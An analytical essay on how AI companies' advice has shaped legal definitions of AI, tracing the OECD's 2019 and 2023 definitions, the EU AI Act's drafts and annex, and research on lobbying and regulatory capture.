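# How AI developers' technical advice shapes the definitions of AI that institutions adopt

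## Why the definition of AI matters and how developers come to advise on it

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) sets out what counts as AI under a statute, standard or other official text. In recent years, many institutions have had to settle on one, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries), the European Union, international standards committees, New York City, American state legislatures, courts and, in 2026, the Vatican. Few legislators, judges or church officials have built an AI system, so most of these institutions sought advice from people who have. Many of those people work for developers, the companies that build AI, and the resulting definitions affect those companies.

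The definition of AI in a law largely determines what the law applies to. If it applies to a company's product, the company may have to test the product, document it or warn the people it affects. Otherwise the company has none of those duties under that law, even if the product causes harm. For example, an automated licence-plate reader is a camera that reads number plates, checks them against a police list and alerts an officer when one matches. A hypothetical ordinance on any system that "recommends" decisions would cover the reader. If the ordinance said "makes" instead, it would not, because the officer still decides whether to stop the car. People disagree about whether plate readers are AI. City employees in Seattle did not regard them as AI, while 80% of the AI researchers in a 2019 survey agreed at least somewhat that they were.

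The scope of a definition can depend on a numerical threshold as well as on its wording. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a comparison of legal definitions of "agentic" AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps), criticises regulators who reserve the term for levels 4 and 5 on a scale of autonomy. Such a definition excludes level 3 agents, which already use software tools and act in repeated steps.

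### Systems, models and weights

An AI model is the component that turns inputs into outputs. In most modern products it is a neural network, a long calculation whose results depend on many stored numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training, in which a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. An AI system is the whole product, made of one or more models plus the software around them, such as the page where a user types a question and the filter that blocks some answers.

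Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose much the same distinction for neural networks in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. In their view, a model consists of trained parameters (the weights) and an architecture (the plan of the calculation), and a system adds everything else, including an interface. The distinction matters because the EU AI Act gives separate obligations to companies that supply models and to those that supply or use systems. It can also matter in criminal law. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that components added around the model had brought out the behaviour.

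Official texts are more useful for defining an AI system than an AI model. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model, and many of those 43 describe a model only as part of a system. An institution that needs to define a model therefore has less to borrow and more reason to ask a company that makes models.

### How researchers and policy documents define AI

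Technical people and policy documents have tended to define AI differently. Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) tried to measure the gap in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*. They ran two surveys of AI researchers in 2019, with 98 and 86 respondents, and read 40 English-language policy documents from 2017 to 2019. They sorted the definitions using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The scheme separates definitions that compare a machine with a human from those that compare it with an ideal standard, such as achieving a specified goal. It also separates definitions about thinking from those about behavior.

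In the first survey, 18 researchers wrote their own definitions of AI, and 72% of these were of the ideal type. In the second survey, which offered ready-made choices, 65% of respondents preferred an ideal-type example and 66% picked an ideal-type category as the most important. Of the definitions in the policy documents, 57% emphasised human thought or behaviour. A cruder check, a search for the word "human", found it in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of the documents' definitions. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

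Eighteen written definitions are a small sample, though the second survey supports the same conclusion. A bigger problem for anyone interested in developers is that the two groups do not separate companies from governments. The researchers came mainly from international and university mailing lists, and the "policy" documents included papers by Microsoft and OpenAI. In the examples Krafft and colleagues chose to illustrate the scheme, Deutsche Telekom defines AI in terms of imitating human intelligence, while the European Commission defines it in terms of systems that act to achieve specific goals.

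Krafft and colleagues argue that definitions based on function cover more of the technology already in use, including license plate readers, while definitions that compare machines with people best fit hypothetical future machines. The claim about human comparisons is now dated, since chatbots do much of what those definitions describe. But the claim about functional definitions still holds, which means that technical advice can widen a law as well as narrow it. Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's 2019 wording partly because it would cover existing devices.

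Sun and colleagues extend this account to 2026 by tracing where definitions of AI come from. They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. Most of the official definitions derive from OECD documents, and the OECD's framework drew on Russell and Norvig's textbook. So the functional style that researchers preferred in 2019 has become the official one in much of the world.

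### Four routes for advice

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article on technology regulation, notes that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from those who have it, and that the dominant companies supplying it have a stake in the outcome. Developers usually give this advice in one of four ways. An institution may appoint a developer's employee to an expert group that works on a text before the public sees it. A developer may submit written comments in a public consultation or send staff to a committee that writes technical standards. Its people may also speak to lawmakers directly, in a public hearing or a private briefing. A conflict of interest, meaning a tie such as pay or shares that could bias advice whether or not it does, can arise in any of these settings, and the rules for handling it differ between them.

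Consultations leave the fullest record of developers' advice. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from American federal agencies. Businesses submitted 709 comments, more than any other group, but comments of equal length from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate, which Tran and colleagues think may reflect a division of labour between companies and the bodies that represent them. They find little support for the idea that companies use comments alone to swamp regulators with technical information. But they counted citations, which would miss an engineer's uncited remark about how a model works, and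 such a remark could alter a definition.

Agencies don't always act on the comments they cite. Tran and colleagues report that a researcher named Love analyzed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments, including ones they reject, to build a record they can defend in court.

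The best recent source on testimony is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The witnesses included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and senior executives of IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. Leach's counts are inconsistent (21 witnesses in one place, "ten of sixteen" from industry in another), but the technology industry clearly supplied the largest share. In about 15 hours of testimony, the participants never reached a firm definition of AI, though they did argue about scope. IBM's Christina Montgomery urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach that makes a general definition less important.

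Private briefings and standards committees are harder to see into, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from interviews.

### What interviews show, and what capture means

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others who work on AI policy, most of them in the United States. They showed each interviewee a table of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting (steering which questions policymakers take up) came up in 15 interviews and advocacy in 13. Influence through academia, for instance by funding research, came up in ten, and information management (choosing what to disclose or withhold) in nine.

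Several answers bear directly on definitions. One interviewee with experience in Congress said that companies like to fight over technical details, where they know more than the officials they deal with. An expert at a technical research organisation described company executives who present "the builders" as the people who really understand AI. In seven interviews, people named this kind of status, technical or social, as an important channel of influence. Another interviewee said that companies had tried to raise the EU AI Act's computing-power thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Only one person suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing down standards committees.

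Not all the interviewees were hostile to the companies. One thought companies might sincerely want workable rules, because badly designed ones are bad for business. Another recalled industry witnesses at a hearing on a different technology who mixed real expertise with points that served their employer's interests. These are opinions, however, and the totals show only how many interviews raised a channel, not what it achieved. Wei and colleagues also did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the companies' own account is missing.

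Wei and colleagues studied regulatory capture, which they say occurs when an industry's influence over public rules produces an outcome against the public interest. The definition by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard University, quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, also requires that the diversion from the public interest be consistent or repeated and come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Carpenter has written in ProMarket that capture ranges from weak to strong and is hard to measure at any strength. Influence alone is therefore not capture. For example, a developer that persuades a committee to drop a definition of AI that covers every spreadsheet has influenced the text, but the public may be better off. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured, though many worried about the amount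 of industry influence. They more often feared weak rules or none than companies using regulation against competitors, which only three interviews touched on.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with an angrier tone. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including private meetings, standard-setting by industry consortia and unauthorised involvement in rulemaking, and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The catalogue is useful, but the frequencies depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection and in 3% of the 75 sampled from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs.

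### Four kinds of evidence

None of these studies traces a single definition from a company's advice to the adopted text. Doing so takes four kinds of evidence, ranked from weakest to strongest, and the same four apply to every definition, from the OECD's to the Vatican's.

1. Access: the developer had a chance to advise.
2. Request: the developer, or a trade body speaking for it, asked for a particular wording.
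3. Match: the adopted text has that wording, or something equivalent.
4. Counterfactual: without the advice, the text would have read differently.

Access is the easiest to establish but the weakest evidence of influence. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft, and that Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This shows that Microsoft had access, but it doesn't connect the company to the wording of any bill.

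A request shows only what somebody wanted. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the new federal railroad commission because it would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars and a senator have cited the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that it contains just a prediction by a man with a stake in the outcome.

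An official definition that matches a company's advice often does not prove that the company influenced it. Both may have copied from the same source, which is plausible for AI because so many official definitions go back to the OECD and one textbook. The advice may also be correct, in which case a competent drafter would have written the same thing without it. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013) argues that few studies correlating rules with industry's wishes can rule out that the public's interest and the industry's happened to coincide. Other people may have asked for the same wording, or the legislator may have used it before the company did. Leach presents the idea that AI is inevitable as one that industry put forward and senators took up, and quotes an Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker both using the image of a genie and its bottle. But Booker used it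 at the first hearing and the executive at the third, and most likely both were using a cliché.

Advice has influenced a definition only if the definition would have been different without it. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, observes that influence, unlike lobbying, can't be seen, because finding it means comparing what regulators did with what they would have done had nobody lobbied them. Researchers can only approximate that comparison. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, distinguishes three ways to do so: following a decision step by step, asking people whom they believe to have been influential, and checking how closely the outcome matches each group's preferences. The step-by-step approach is the most useful for studying a definition. The best evidence for it is a series of dated drafts in which the wording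 changes soon after a submission that only one party made, ideally with an official's note giving the reason.

Participants' own accounts can help, but they should be read with some caution. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) used data from 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents to argue that groups that lose a regulatory fight are more likely to call the process captured. A developer's claim to have shaped a text needs similar caution, because companies and their lobbyists have reasons to look effective.

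## The OECD definition of 2019 and its revision in 2023

Most official definitions of an AI system copy or adapt one that the OECD adopted in 2019 and revised in 2023. The definition is part of the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, a short, non-binding set of principles that 42 countries initially endorsed. Legislatures have since put much of the definition's wording into binding laws, so anyone who influenced it may also have influenced those laws.

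### The expert group of 2018 and 2019

The OECD's committee on digital policy, which consists of government delegates, agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group on AI, known as AIGO. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the history that accompanies the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The committee used the group's final document to write a draft, which it approved on 14–15 March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May. Two of the experts worked at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whose *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) also reports that the experts made proposals, which the OECD then reviewed and developed.

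The OECD lists 55 participants. Governments and the European Commission sent 33 of them (60%). Business at OECD (BIAC), the OECD's official business advisory body, sent four. Similar bodies for trade unions, civil society and technical organisations together sent five, and the other 13 were invited experts.

Nine of the 55 (16%) worked for companies or AI laboratories. The business delegates included Barry O'Brien of IBM and Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft. The invited experts included Verity Harding of DeepMind, which shares a parent company with Google, and Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. Element AI, Cosmo Tech and Telekom Innovation Laboratories had one person each, and the list gives no employer for the other two business delegates. At least five of the nine had "policy" or "government" in their job titles, so the developers' advice did not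 necessarily come from engineers.

Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, and Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's telecommunications regulator, moderated the subgroup on "What is AI", so no company employee led it. The OECD also thanks eight outside experts for helping the subgroups. One of them, Michael Witbrock, headed a laboratory at IBM Research, but the OECD doesn't specify which subgroup he helped.

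Developers therefore had access, though they were a small minority. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB), a business association, made a stronger claim after an OECD meeting in July 2019, writing that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the Recommendation through the expert group. (The two business delegates without a listed employer were therefore probably from Facebook and Google.) But the USCIB was describing its own members' work on the whole Recommendation, which contains ten principles as well as the definitions. It did not mention any phrase that a company had proposed.

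### What the experts wrote and what the governments adopted

The expert group published its own definition, which Sun and colleagues quote, in a report on its work. It describes a machine-based system that can influence its environment by making recommendations, predictions or decisions "for a given set of Objectives". The system does this by perceiving an environment, turning what it perceives into a model, and using the model to work out options. A spam filter, for example, reads incoming messages, has a statistical model of spam, and uses it to decide where each message goes.

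The text that ministers adopted is shorter and omits the three steps. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for "human-defined" objectives. A second sentence adds that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. "Human-defined" does not appear in the experts' definition, so it was probably added while governments were drafting, but the OECD's history of the Recommendation does not record who suggested it.

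Both versions list recommendations among the outputs, so they cover products such as the licence-plate reader, which leave the final decision to a human. The experts' report is less clear on this point. It describes an AI system as having sensors, an "operational logic" and actuators (the parts that act on the world). Sun and colleagues point out that a strict reading would exclude software that calculates a credit score, because a bank employee, not the software, approves the loan. A diagram in the same report avoids this problem by allowing people to serve as sensors and actuators.

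In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, the US Congress defined AI using the OECD's first sentence followed by the experts' three steps, nearly word for word. Custis, Walker and colleagues reproduce the definition in *Lineage Entries*, a collection of commentaries on AI definitions. The experts had allowed for models built by people as well as by machines, but the Act mentions only analysis "in an automated manner". A company selling software that runs on handwritten rules could use that phrase to argue that the Act's definition does not cover the software.

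### The textbook explanation

Lobbying isn't needed to explain most of the 2019 definition. Russell and Norvig's textbook describes AI as the study of agents, meaning things that perceive an environment and act on it. The book separates an "agent function", an abstract rule linking whatever the agent has perceived to an action, from an "agent program", the software that carries out the rule on a real machine. Its formula is

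agent = architecture + program,

where the architecture consists of the sensors, the actuators and a computing device.

Sun and colleagues compared the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, from 2009, with the OECD expert group's report. The group's "AI system" is almost identical to the textbook's agent. Its "operational logic", a term rarely used elsewhere in the literature, is nearly the same as the textbook's agent function, and the two works have similar diagrams. The group named Russell and Norvig as its source.

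The textbook is not wholly independent of the industry, because Peter Norvig was a research director at Google both when the third edition came out and when the expert group met. But its first edition, which already treated AI as the study of agents, appeared in 1995, three years before Google was founded. Neither Norvig nor Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, is on the group's list of participants. A group of academics with no company members could easily have borrowed the same framework.

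The textbook can't explain every part of the 2019 definition, including the term "human-defined". Company members may have argued for or against particular words, or recommended the textbook. But the only evidence that developers influenced the definition is their access and a general claim of credit. The evidence for the textbook's influence is much stronger, because the borrowed structure is visible and the borrowers acknowledged it.

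### The changes of 2023

By 2023 the OECD was using the initials AIGO for a different body, a working party of government delegates set up in 2022. The working party and the digital policy committee approved a revised definition in a joint session on 16 October 2023, and the OECD's Council adopted it on 8 November. The committee approved an explanatory memorandum on 15 December. The memorandum is a good guide to how the OECD wants people to read the definition, but because it was approved after the definition was adopted, it is weaker evidence of why delegates chose each word.

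| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "machine-based system" | unchanged |
| Objectives | "a given set of human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| What the system does | can "make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus "content" |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
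| How systems differ | "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD gave its reasons in a post soon after the Council's decision. The Living Library, a website that republishes extracts on governance, credits the post to Stuart Russell. Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, had by then become an adviser to the OECD.

**Objectives.** The OECD said it replaced "human-defined" because scientists agree that an AI system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. One of its examples was ChatGPT, whose objectives nobody programs directly. The model acquires them partly by imitating text that people wrote and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer. According to the memorandum, which the OECD summarises in *What is AI?* (2024), objectives can also be implicit in rules, as when a driving system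 must stop at red lights, or in training data, in which case the engineer may not know what they are. Some systems learn more about their objectives by interacting with people.

This change helped regulators, because under the old wording a developer could have argued that its chatbot was not an AI system since no human had defined the chatbot's objectives. Custis, a computer scientist, gives the example of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which AI models guide the development of another model under principles that people have written. People are involved indirectly, and she thinks the new wording seems to allow for that.

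Margaret Mitchell disagrees in her commentary on the revision for Custis and colleagues' collection. She finds "implicit objective" unclear to both regulators and engineers, and objects that the change removes the people who make AI from its definition. Mitchell is chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, so this criticism also comes from inside the industry. The OECD answers in the memorandum that an objective can always be traced to a human who started the development process. It also deliberately left liability out of the definition. The old phrase would not have made any developer liable, but it did remind readers that someone chose the system's purpose.

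The OECD added "infers" to stress the role of input, which can include rules as well as data. In its example, an image-recognition system infers when it passes a picture's pixels through a neural network and produces a label. In the memorandum, the term also covers deriving a model from data while the system is being built.

It is harder to say who benefited here. Mitchell argues that rule-based programs such as ELIZA, an early chatbot, do not infer in either the everyday or the technical sense, and that the definition also excludes Deep Blue, the chess computer. If she is right, companies that sell rule-based software benefited because the definition does not cover their products. The OECD reads its own text more broadly. Its memorandum includes systems in which people supply the knowledge by hand, and gives Deep Blue as an example of a machine that finds good moves by reasoning ahead. Mitchell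 also thinks the definition includes too much, since it would cover conventional weather forecasting, which uses equations from physics to turn sensor readings into predictions.

The OECD concedes that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, only a continuum. This is reasonable for a non-binding text, but it caused more difficulty once the EU copied "infers" into a statute, because companies need to know whether the law covers their products.

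The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, which produces text, images and video. The OECD says this did not strictly widen the definition, because content is technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision. But a developer of image generators might have argued that its systems fell outside the old wording, and the addition removed that argument. The definition in American federal law still doesn't include the word. Nathan Walker, who wrote the commentary on the 2020 Act, thinks the Act can be read to cover generative AI, though its wording leaves room for dispute.

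The OECD added adaptiveness to the definition because some systems keep changing after release, such as a voice recogniser that adjusts to its user. The text says only that systems "vary" in adaptiveness, so it still covers a system that never changes. The addition matters more for what regulators may ask of developers than for which systems the definition covers. As the memorandum explains, the results of a safety test done before release may no longer hold once the system has adapted, and checking every future version is much harder than checking one that stays fixed. Developers of adaptive systems therefore have the most to lose if a regulator takes this problem seriously.

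The other edits are smaller. The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too, and to match other international texts. It also changed "influencing" to "can influence", which seems to mean that an output only has to be capable of having an effect. The OECD shows this edit in its post but does not explain it.

### Who wanted the revision

Except for the word "infers", which may offer a loophole, the changes either widened the definition or ruled out arguments for a narrow reading. Companies trying to escape regulation are unlikely to have asked for such changes. They might have supported them for other reasons, since a company that sells in many countries benefits if those countries all define AI the same way.

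Governments had strong reasons of their own to revise the definition. The OECD described the revision as a timely chance to align its definition with rules being developed in the European Union and Japan, and it wanted the definition to stay technically accurate after the arrival of generative AI. These reasons would explain the timing and much of the content even if industry had no influence.

Developers had access to the OECD in 2023. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) lists Russell and Francesca Rossi, IBM's global leader for AI ethics, among the group's co-chairs. The group studied the long-term future of AI, and nothing in its stated purpose connects it to the new wording. The public had little chance to affect the text. The OECD received what it called an unprecedented number of comments on LinkedIn, but only after member countries had approved the definition.

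Russell's part is better documented, though he is an academic, not a developer. If he wrote the post, he was at least trusted to explain the revision, and he may have helped draft it. The technical examples in the post and the memorandum are consistent with his having helped draft the revision or only explained it.

### How the definition spread

Sun and colleagues' review shows how widely the OECD's wording has spread. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges adapting its 2023 definition from the OECD's 2019 text and the international standard ISO/IEC 22989. The standard refers to the expert group's report, so the two sources are not fully independent. In a report to ministers, the OECD (2024) wrote that the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI had adopted the revised definition. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same words.

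The OECD and the EU influenced each other's definitions. The European Commission adapted the OECD's 2019 definition for its first draft of the AI Act in 2021. The OECD then revised its own definition with the Act in mind, and the EU brought the Act's final text closer to the revised definition.

Sun and colleagues traced citations and shared phrases but did not study lobbying, so their family tree of texts also can't show who influenced the first one. The later copies would look the same whether IBM had dictated the 2019 definition or no company had commented on it. The tree doesn't show why each institution copied the wording, either. Some may have thought it was good, while others may have wanted a definition that dozens of governments had already accepted.

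There is a record of industry asking for the definition to be adopted, but not of it asking for the wording. Custis and colleagues report that BSA, a software trade association, recommended the OECD's definition in its comments on a 2023 bill. BSA's members include Microsoft, IBM, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. Walker says the version in American law has had wide industry support, but Mitchell knows of no practitioners who use the revised definition and doubts that industry accepts it. Both may be right, because a trade association can want all legislatures to use one definition even if its members' engineers never use it.

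Developers may also have influenced the OECD's use of the word "model", though less deliberately. In 2019 the expert group used it, much as the textbook did, to mean a representation of the outside world that the system consults. But developers were already calling any neural network a model, whether or not it represented anything, and large language models now make decisions themselves. In 2022 the OECD kept the old definition in its text but replaced "operational logic" with "AI model" in its diagram. The 2024 memorandum describes a model as a core component that a system uses "to make inferences from inputs to produce outputs".

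Sun and colleagues attribute this shift to changes in technology more than to deliberate redefinition. No company needed to ask for it, because developers' everyday vocabulary had become the normal way to speak about AI. They also find that the OECD used several incompatible senses of "model" in one document. This inconsistency matters little in a non-binding text but more in the EU AI Act, where companies' duties depend on the distinction between model and system.

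### AI agents

The version of the OECD Recommendation in force in 2026 defines AI systems, their lifecycle, AI actors, AI knowledge and stakeholders, but not AI agents. The OECD describes agents in a working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), which surveys existing definitions and compares them with the OECD's definition of an AI system.

According to a summary, the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue complex objectives over a longer period with little supervision, though many people use the two terms interchangeably. If a legislature copied the OECD's distinction into a rule on agentic AI, the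 rule could leave out a single-agent product, however capable.

The basic idea of perceiving and acting again comes from Russell and Norvig. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources the OECD paper reviewed mentioned objectives and outputs, but only four mentioned data or input. The OECD had stressed input when it added "infers" in 2023, so its general definition gives input more emphasis than the usual definitions of agents do.

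Two OECD staff members, Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, prepared the paper. PPC Land lists comments from 16 national delegations, Business at OECD and a civil society council, as well as a workshop with more than 190 experts. Russell and Rossi, who had co-chaired the Expert Group on AI Futures when it discussed plans for a study of agentic AI in March 2025, also contributed. Business at OECD also held a webinar for policymakers, *AI Agents and the World of Work*, at which Salesforce and Workday presented their own agents.

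So developers had access again, through an IBM employee in a senior advisory role and through their official business body. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), which apply to its network of AI experts, include a section on conflicts of interest. But tracing what any adviser contributed can be difficult. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Revised Summary* (2025) notes that the March meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

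## The definition of an AI system in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring and education. Most other AI systems face few requirements or none. These rules apply only to products that meet the Act's definition of an AI system in Article 3(1).

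The Act's definition of an AI system changed at every stage of the legislative process. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected Parliament each prepared their own version. Negotiators agreed on a joint text in December 2023.

### The High-Level Expert Group

The European Commission had started work on a definition in 2018, when it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to advise it. The Commission called for up to 30 members but appointed 52, as it announced in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). According to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*, they included people from Google, IBM, SAP and the digital rights group Access Now.

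Some members later left, and the Commission replaced them. Breton (2022), answering a parliamentary question for the Commission, gave the final membership as 50: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Industry held 46% of the seats, while companies and AI laboratories made up 16% of the OECD's expert group. An investigative article, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, counts 26 business representatives among 56 members, probably because it includes people who left. The Commission checked declarations of interests from experts who sat in a personal capacity. It chose the representatives of organisations for their competence, experience and seniority.

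The group's first definition, published in *A definition of AI* (2018), started from the Commission's wording of April 2018, which described systems that analyse their environment and act "with some degree of autonomy" to achieve specific goals. The group removed the reference to autonomy and described systems "designed by humans" that perceive their environment, reason about what they perceive and decide on the best action to reach a given goal. Like the OECD's experts, the group cited Russell and Norvig's textbook.

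In April 2019 the group's ethics guidelines gave a revised definition, which describes AI systems as "software (and possibly also hardware)" and adds that they can either use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model. The European Round Table for Industry's *ERT Expert Paper Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quoted this version a month before the Commission proposed the Act.

The 2018 definition also lists techniques that count as AI: machine learning, robotics and "machine reasoning", which includes planning, knowledge representation, search and optimisation. The group did not write this list for a statute, and warned that its account of the field was "a very crude oversimplification".

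### The 2021 proposal and Annex I

The Commission's proposal made a list of techniques part of the legal definition. Boone (2023), in *The challenge of defining artificial intelligence in the EU AI Act*, reproduces the text. An AI system was "software that is developed with one or more of the techniques" in Annex I and that could, for "human-defined objectives", generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. Annex I had three parts:

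- (a) machine learning, including deep learning;
- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply knowledge that people have written down as rules;
- (c) statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

The Commission would have had the power to update the annex as technology changed. Boone accepts that this would have helped the law last, but objects that the Commission could have changed the law's scope without going through Parliament and the Council.

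The main sentence adapts the OECD's 2019 definition. Like the expert group's list, the annex includes machine learning, knowledge representation, reasoning, search and optimisation. It also includes statistical approaches and Bayesian estimation, which do not appear in the group's definition. If the Commission drew on the group's list, a body in which companies held nearly half the seats helped make the proposal broad.

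Business Recorder's *Google cautions EU on AI rule-making* reports that Google criticised the EU's definition of AI as too broad in feedback to the European Commission, which was still deciding how to regulate AI. The Commission proposed a broad definition anyway.

### What companies asked for

Trade bodies that represent developers agreed that the proposed definition covered too much, but they suggested different remedies.

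The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments concerning the European Commission's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) argued that statistical approaches and search and optimisation methods are "generally not considered AI". The Chamber also wanted the definition to mention autonomy, which the proposal mentioned only in a recital (an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law). In the same comments, it asked for a technology-neutral law that would focus on outcomes rather than techniques, which is hard to reconcile with excluding a product because of the technique it uses.

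DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for digital technology companies, made the same complaint about "basic" algorithms. It suggested limiting the definition to techniques that might pose a high risk, for instance because they keep evolving. It also noted that it had taken part in the High-Level Expert Group. That group had named search and optimisation as AI techniques, but DIGITALEUROPE now said that software using them would not conventionally count as AI. It may not have agreed with everything the group wrote, but the contrast makes it harder to treat its complaint as neutral technical advice.

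BSA, the software trade association, wanted the law to cover only software that is "genuinely AI" and singled out parts (b) and (c) of the annex, but it offered no replacement wording. The request was of little help to drafters, because the definition had to settle what is genuinely AI. BSA was more precise about other terms. It pointed out that the industry distinguishes models from systems, and it preferred "deployer" to the proposal's "user" for an organisation that puts AI into use.

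Bitkom (2022), a German association representing more than 2,700 digital companies, had asked the Commission to delete "inference and deductive engines" and "statistical approaches" from the annex. It was also considering whether to recommend adding the OECD's sentence on autonomy. In a footnote, it observed that humans do not have to define an AI system's objectives, because one system's predictions can supply another's objectives.

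The European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a joint statement by seven national AI associations, differed most from the others. The Forum too called the definition too broad and asked for one limited to "real AI applications". But it also wanted the Act's bans and duties to cover other technology with an equivalent effect. Otherwise, it warned, a company could build a prohibited or high-risk product without using anything the law defined as AI. Companies that sell AI had a commercial reason to ask for this, since they would otherwise compete with unregulated products that did the same job.

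Not every developer made the definition a priority. Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021), a summary of the company's response to the Commission, asks the EU to add the role of "deployer" but does not mention the definition of an AI system.

### The Council's narrower drafts

Bitkom quotes the compromise text that Slovenia, then chairing the Council, produced on 29 November 2021. Under this text, an AI system had to receive data and inputs from machines or people, infer "how to achieve a given set of human-defined objectives" through "learning, reasoning or modelling" with a technique from Annex I, and generate outputs. The inference requirement was new, and a developer's use of a listed technique was no longer enough for a system to qualify.

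The word "infers" was therefore in the EU's draft two years before the OECD added it to its definition. None of the trade bodies' requests described above included the word. A more likely source is the OECD expert group's 2019 definition, which referred to "machine and/or human-based" inputs and to "model inference". Bitkom welcomed the Council's text, although it had wanted inference engines removed from the annex.

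On 25 November 2022 the Council produced another text, which Boone describes as substantially narrower than the Commission's. It dropped part (c) of the annex and moved the other two parts into the definition. An AI system would operate "with elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve its objectives using machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both. The objectives no longer had to be "human-defined". A recital excluded any system that uses "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

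### The argument over a broad or narrow definition

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the most sustained case for a narrow definition. Its *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) argued that the Commission's version would regulate a broad range of ordinary software at considerable cost. Another Center article, Grady's *EU Finally Moving Forward with Machine Learning Act*, went further and proposed limiting the law to machine learning. Grady argues that worries about transparency, autonomy and responsibility apply only to systems that learn from data, so regulating older techniques would add costs without addressing a new danger. Grady puts the cost of compliance alone at up to €400,000. *EU AI Act* (2023), a summary of the debate by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports a related fear in industry that the definition would cover simple spreadsheet calculations.

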